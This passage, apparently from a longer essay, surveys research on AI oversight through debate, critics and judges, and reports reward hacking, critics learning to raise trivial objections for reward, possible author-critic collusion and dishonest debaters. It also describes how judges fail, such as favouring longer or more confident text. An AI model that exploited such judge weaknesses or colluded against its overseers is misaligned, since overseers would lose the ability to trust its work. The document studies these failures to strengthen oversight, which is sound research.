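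Groups of early-career researchers who worked as equals had the highest score, 8.08. Groups of experts from different fields had the lowest, 4.65, even though their personas were meant to bring different perspectives. A model rated the experts' proposals higher for overall quality, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88.

Chen and colleagues found that whether expert personas suppress new ideas depends on how the agents communicate. When all the agents spoke as equals, senior personas produced more variety than junior ones. The low score seems to come from combining expertise with a hierarchy or fixed expert roles, so a user can't predict a persona's effect without knowing how the group works.

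Adding agents to a group added little variety, since most of what they contributed overlapped with what the group already had. The variety score per agent fell from 1.03 in groups of three to 0.47 in groups of seven, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

Chen and colleagues also compared ordinary discussion with two ways of delaying full contact between agents. In the first, which comes from research on human groups, every agent wrote down its ideas before reading anyone else's. These groups began with the most varied ideas. In the second, the agents talked in small subgroups whose members changed at random each round. The variety of their ideas rebounded partway through, and in the later rounds these groups had the largest share of replies that a model rated as critical or new. Since the rating combined disagreement with novelty, some of these replies may have offered a new idea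 without criticizing anything.

Subgroups did not increase the variety of ideas for every model. Groups that ran on o1-mini, an early reasoning model, produced less varied ideas with subgroups than without, although the personas also differed in that comparison. GPT-5.1's proposals stayed within a narrow range under every arrangement tested.

Agents can also produce different material when they work alone than when they talk. In Yao's experiment, separate answers, repeated self-questioning and group discussion produced largely different opinions, so combining all three gave a wider range than the best one alone. Agents that write first and talk later could provide both kinds of material, as long as someone keeps the first drafts.

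Chen and colleagues measured variety, not correctness. They warn that pushing for variety on questions with established answers, such as those in physics, may lead models to invent things.

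## What oversight needs from separate roles

A team of agents succeeds if its joint answer is correct, whichever member found it. An overseer has to decide whether to rely on work that someone else did and that it often couldn't do itself. It therefore needs someone who did not make the errors to see them.

This changes what each agent should be open to. In the laundry example, the agent that had miscounted helped its team by adopting its peer's answer. A critic that adopts the author's answer may also end up right, but the overseer then has only the author's count.

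| Role | What it may be persuaded of | What should persuade it |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate | That a peer's answer is better than its own | A good argument, or evidence that the peer is reliable |
| Advocate | That it can't defend its answer any further, which it concedes openly | A rebuttal that it can't meet |
| Critic | That the author's answer is sound | Its own check of the work |
| Judge | Either answer | Claims it has checked, and objections that nobody could meet |

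### Debate before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train AI systems on tasks too difficult for people to judge directly. Two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and both learn by playing many games. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game.

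One of their examples shows why this might be true. Alice says how many prime numbers there are below about a million. The judge can't count them, so Alice must also state the count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of those two counts is false too, and Bob says which. Alice then has to divide that half in the same way, and after about 20 divisions they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and whether that one number is prime.

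Irving and colleagues formalised debate for an idealised judge that can perform only quick calculations. If both debaters play perfectly, such a judge can settle any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer would take. They present this result as an analogy because it doesn't establish that people are good enough judges. For instance, a human judge may keep a false belief whatever the opposing debater says.

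In the proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Most experiments instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, to test whether the correct side wins.

### Why the advocates should hold their ground

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice had suggested Hawaii instead of raising the passport problem, the judge should have ruled against her, because she would have abandoned Alaska without showing anything wrong with Bali.

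The judge in a debate sees only one of the many lines of argument the agents could have pursued. That line is good evidence about the rest only if each agent has chosen its best case and has to stand by it. An agent therefore shouldn't be able to switch to a new suggestion partway through, even if the suggestion would be reasonable in a conversation among friends.

An experiment with images of handwritten digits shows how much this commitment can matter. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 74.4% of the games. The honest player's win rate rose to 88.9% when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, even though the liar could try all nine false digits and needed only one to work. The players were search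 programs, so the experiment tests the structure of the game, not argument in words.

If advocates settle their dispute between themselves, the judge may never learn what it was about. In the concert example, both agents ended on the same wrong answer, so a judge who saw only the final answers would find no disagreement. If the first agent had been required to keep defending its correct figure of 40, the judge could have checked both figures against the reported audience.

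Advocates instructed to defend opposite claims can still end up saying the same thing in different words. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, expected that models trained to be truthful might do this, so they required each debater to argue consistently from one general view of the topic.

Irving and colleagues rely on each agent gaining from exposing the other's lies. They reject the seemingly safer option of rewarding both agents whenever both are honest, because nobody has a definition of honesty that could serve as the reward, and the agents could earn it by telling consistent lies.

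### Experiments in which the judge lacked the evidence

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't and had to choose between two answers. Each debater defended one answer for three rounds and could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, a single adviser argued for one of the answers while the judge asked the adviser questions. The table shows how often the judges were right.

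| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

*Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that experimenters assign the adviser in this kind of comparison a wrong answer half the time. A judge that always believed the adviser would therefore score 50%. The model judges scored 54%, so they could barely tell good advice from bad. An adviser that chose its own answer would probably be right more often, so this comparison somewhat favors debate.

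Khan and colleagues also made the speakers more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model preferred. The judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when advisers were. Greater persuasiveness helped the debater with the correct answer more than it helped the opponent. This supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least where a quotation can settle the question.

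*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found a similar contrast when researchers trained the speakers. Debaters used more evidence as training went on, while lone advisers, who have less need of evidence without an opponent, used less. Most of the quotations in the advisers' second speeches repeated those in their first.

Because the judges couldn't read the stories, some of the benefit may have come from the quotations alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage. They also summarise *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and others, 2024), which extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, where debate's lead over a single adviser was smaller. Carro and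 colleagues report that debate did not consistently beat simply asking the judge when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

### When a critic helps a judge who can see the work

Elasky and colleagues studied programming problems and visual puzzles. A proposer writes a solution and defends it, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker judge, which sees the problem and the solution, decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic, so no agent has to argue for an answer it thinks is wrong.

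The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct solutions and recognizing incorrect ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of debater and judge, and made no difference in the other two.

Two conditions separated the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. In the three successful combinations, judges checked the work themselves in at least 91% of the correct verdicts they gave after a critic had spoken. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, one of the failures, the judge did so in 67% to 82% of correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it mostly summarized the critic's opinion instead of testing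 it. The successful combinations were also the most capable ones, and five cases are too few to separate the effect of these conditions from that of general ability.

The critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals hardly changed the judge's verdicts. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second adviser did not help as much, so the benefit did not come simply from giving the judge more text.

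Carro and colleagues ran debates for human judges about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, with Claude Opus 4.5 playing both debaters. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the people began with a false general belief about the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, whereas with a single adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

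The improvement is statistically significant, but about half of it only brought the judges up to the 50% they would have scored by guessing. With roughly a hundred people in each condition, the final 57.6% has a standard error of about five points. The experiment is better evidence that debate can weaken a mistaken belief than that it makes people reliable judges.

AI judges had mixed results in the same debates. When the researchers gave them no beliefs to start from, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite significant, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. An accurate judge that hears a wrong answer well defended has far more correct verdicts to lose than wrong ones to fix. If it is right 85% of the time before a debate, its accuracy will drop unless the share of wrong verdicts the debate corrects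 is nearly six times the share of correct verdicts it spoils.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two expert models work through their disagreements step by step and a judge assesses the resulting consensus. With the weakest judge, this method did better than debate by 6.3% on average, but with two stronger judges it did worse than debate by 3.7% and 2.8%. The paper suggests that a weak judge finds it easier to verify a consensus than to decide between two sophisticated arguments, while a strong judge can learn from the conflict.

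That comparison used only one pair of experts, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but the explanation is plausible. However, if one expert talks the other into an error, their consensus will hide it unless the overseer keeps their original answers.

### Using debate to train a model

A judge's weaknesses matter more when developers use its verdicts as rewards in training, because the model learns whatever earns approval, including habits that exploit those weaknesses. This problem is known as reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) examined whether a critic could reduce it.

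Researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard math problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In ordinary training, the judge read only the solution. In debate training, the same model also learned to criticize solutions. If a fraction r of the judge's votes accepted a solution, its author received a reward of r and the critic received 1 − r. They used the answer key only to measure accuracy.

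In ordinary training, the rewards kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept its accuracy close to its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% in ordinary training and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward, so debate with a critic closed about 45% of the gap between those two.

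Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two extra points. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop. Kenton and colleagues also tested a weakened judge that could not reason at length. With that judge, letting the author answer the critic helped further, though it had not helped with the normal judge.

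These benefits depended on keeping each critique between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer critiques and soon won almost every time, because the judge tended to favour longer text. The limit prevented this but also left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Mathematics is also a favourable test, because a judge can often check a step. Kenton and colleagues don't yet know whether the method works where correctness is harder to define.

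### When an honest critic can't find the flaw

In the prime-number example, Bob can always tell which half of the range has the false count. In other problems, he may know that a conclusion is wrong without knowing where the argument fails. A dishonest Alice can exploit this by splitting an easy question into many hard subclaims. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Theorists had already dealt with a related difficulty, which was that the 2018 analysis allowed the honest debater an enormous amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which the number of steps the honest side needs grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

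*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses hidden flaws by giving the two agents different tasks. The prover divides the problem into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low and says which, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps that must all be correct. In the original debate, an honest critic who can't locate the mistake has to point at one step and will probably choose a correct one. An estimator can instead give every step a 99% chance of being correct. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being sound, so the estimator can doubt the conclusion without knowing which step is wrong.

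The protocol is safe without a technical condition called stability, but it needs that condition to be useful. Without stability, an honest estimator can still win against any incorrect argument from a dishonest prover, but the protocol may fail to establish some true conclusions. This result is about idealised agents and does not show whether trained language models would play the game well.

### Judges who believe the confident side

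Debate assumes that the better case can persuade the judge, not just the more forceful one. Agarwal and Khanna (2025) tested this in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions, such as the belief that sharks can't get cancer. One agent explained the correct answer neutrally, and another argued forcefully for a false one without admitting any doubt. A judge from the same model family read both statements once, chose an answer and stated its confidence.

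They counted an error for more if the judge was confident. Let $o_i$ be 1 if the judge chose the false answer to question i and 0 otherwise, and let $c_i$ be its confidence, which combines its own rating with the probability the model gave its choice. Their measure is

$$\frac{\sum_i o_i c_i}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

If a judge is wrong on two questions out of ten, with a confidence of 0.9 on those two and 0.6 on the other eight, its error rate is 20%, but weighting each answer by confidence raises it to 27%.

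Agarwal and Khanna found that all five open models they tested, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, could be persuaded to give false answers, often with high confidence. Most were least vulnerable when each statement was limited to 90 to 120 words. Most were misled more on ordinary questions than on those written to be tricky, perhaps because ordinary questions contain no sign of a trick.

Only the false answer had an advocate, and nobody could reply, so the result shows the danger of leaving the correct answer undefended more than a weakness of debate. We also can't tell how much the forceful style contributed, because a judge may already have accepted the misconception. Still, a judge can be swayed by confidence even if it isn't especially agreeable. Yao and colleagues' judge, whose accuracy hardly changed when they told it to be more agreeable, might have this weakness too.

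Using several judges is one possible protection, provided they don't simply persuade one another. Carro and colleagues prompted AI judges with true or false beliefs about a topic, then had panels of them judge a debate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels that voted without discussion scored 53.8%.

In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer in 16.5% of cases and a wrong one in only 8.6%. When the seven judges ran on various models and had different personas, those in the minority gave up correct answers less often (11.1%) than wrong ones (27.8%). Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. For human judges, discussion after the debate did not raise accuracy, while weighting votes by confidence brought it to 65.3%, the highest in the human experiments.

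### Why a separate title is not enough

A separate reviewer adds safety only where its errors differ from the author's. Suppose an author makes 10 mistakes in 100 answers. A reviewer that misses 30% of them leaves three, while one with the author's blind spots might miss 90% and leave nine.

You can't tell which of these cases applies from the reviewer's overall accuracy, because a reviewer that approved all 100 answers would be right about 90 of them and catch none of the 10 mistakes. Making different errors from the author isn't enough either. A reviewer that tossed a coin would make errors unrelated to the author's and catch half the mistakes, but it would also reject half the good answers.

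The second premise is that models often make the same errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a similarity measure called CAPA to compare models and finds that their mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, strengthens the trend. The paper calls its analysis of the causes preliminary. If the trend continues, choosing a reviewer from another developer will provide less protection than one might expect.

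To measure this similarity, an overseer has to look at what the reviewer does with the author's mistakes, not just count how often the two models agree. Agreement rises with accuracy even when the models' errors are independent. Two models with independent errors that are each right 90% of the time are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If each is right 60% of the time, that falls to 52%.

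Messages between agents can also lead them to make the same errors, as they did in Batra and colleagues' debates. A reviewer that reads the author's explanation first may start from the author's mistake. On the visual puzzles in Elasky and colleagues' study, errors came mostly from adopting the proposer's way of looking at the problem.

Calling one copy of a model the author and another the reviewer doesn't by itself create a check. If both copies have the same training, information and conversation history, the reviewer title may change only how the second copy writes.

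Oversight does not always require different models. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the author and critic were the same model, and the critic still kept the judge reliable. Their opposed rewards gave the critic a reason to look for mistakes that the author had a reason to hide. A model can also recognize some errors that it would make itself. The debaters in Elasky and colleagues' study solved 60% to 74% of the problems but were right 76% to 91% of the time when they checked solutions. Approving every solution would have scored no better than the solving rate, so the checking did catch errors.

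Irving and colleagues even favour using one model for both sides, because a debater that is much stronger than its opponent may be able to lie without being caught. This conflicts with the first premise. Two copies of a model are evenly matched but have the same gaps in their knowledge, so a debate between them won't expose a mistake that the model can't recognize in either role. Different models may fill each other's gaps, but they may not be evenly matched.

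### Does a critic that must object cause false alarms?

A critic whose role requires an objection will object even to correct work. As with any assigned dissent, the judge can then learn only from the critic's argument, not from the fact that it objected.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the critic objects to all 1,000. The judge accepts 80% of the valid objections and 10% of the unfounded ones. It therefore rejects 40 wrong answers and 95 correct ones, so only about 30% of its rejections are justified. If the critic instead approves 90% of the correct answers and still objects to every wrong one, the judge rejects the same 40 wrong answers but only nine or ten correct ones, and about 81% of its rejections are justified.

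This is a strong reason to let critics agree. Elasky and colleagues' critics could agree, and in the three successful combinations judges approved 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer wrong solutions without rejecting noticeably more correct ones. When these critics made mistakes, they mostly approved bad solutions and seldom invented faults.

However, a critic that is allowed to agree may stop doing so during training. Kenton and colleagues told one version of their critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and it learned to object to small ambiguities in the wording of problems. A version told to attack every solution learned the same behaviour. Both received more reward when the judge rejected the solution, and this outweighed the first version's instruction to confirm correct ones.

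A developer could address this by rewarding the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether or not that means agreeing with the author. Kenton and colleagues tried this with an answer key, and the critic improved only slowly. Without an answer key, the developer would have to trust the judge to decide when the critic should agree, and the author and critic might collude if both gained from agreement.

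For now, the judge has to filter out weak objections. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, trivial complaints rarely won a majority of the judge's votes. The weakened judge was much easier to sway.

False alarms also do less damage in oversight than in a team. A teammate that gives in to a bad objection replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, but if an author keeps its answer while a judge considers the objection, the correct answer stands once the judge dismisses it. Elasky and colleagues argue that even a mistaken rejection may do less harm in training than a mistaken approval, because the rejection only withholds a reward, whereas the approval teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

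That argument has limits when the judge is a person with little time. In the example where the critic always objects, 19 out of 20 objections are unfounded, and a person who has read a few dozen may stop checking them carefully. An overseer can test for this by mixing in answers already known to be right or wrong, then counting how often the critic objects to each kind and how often the judge agrees.
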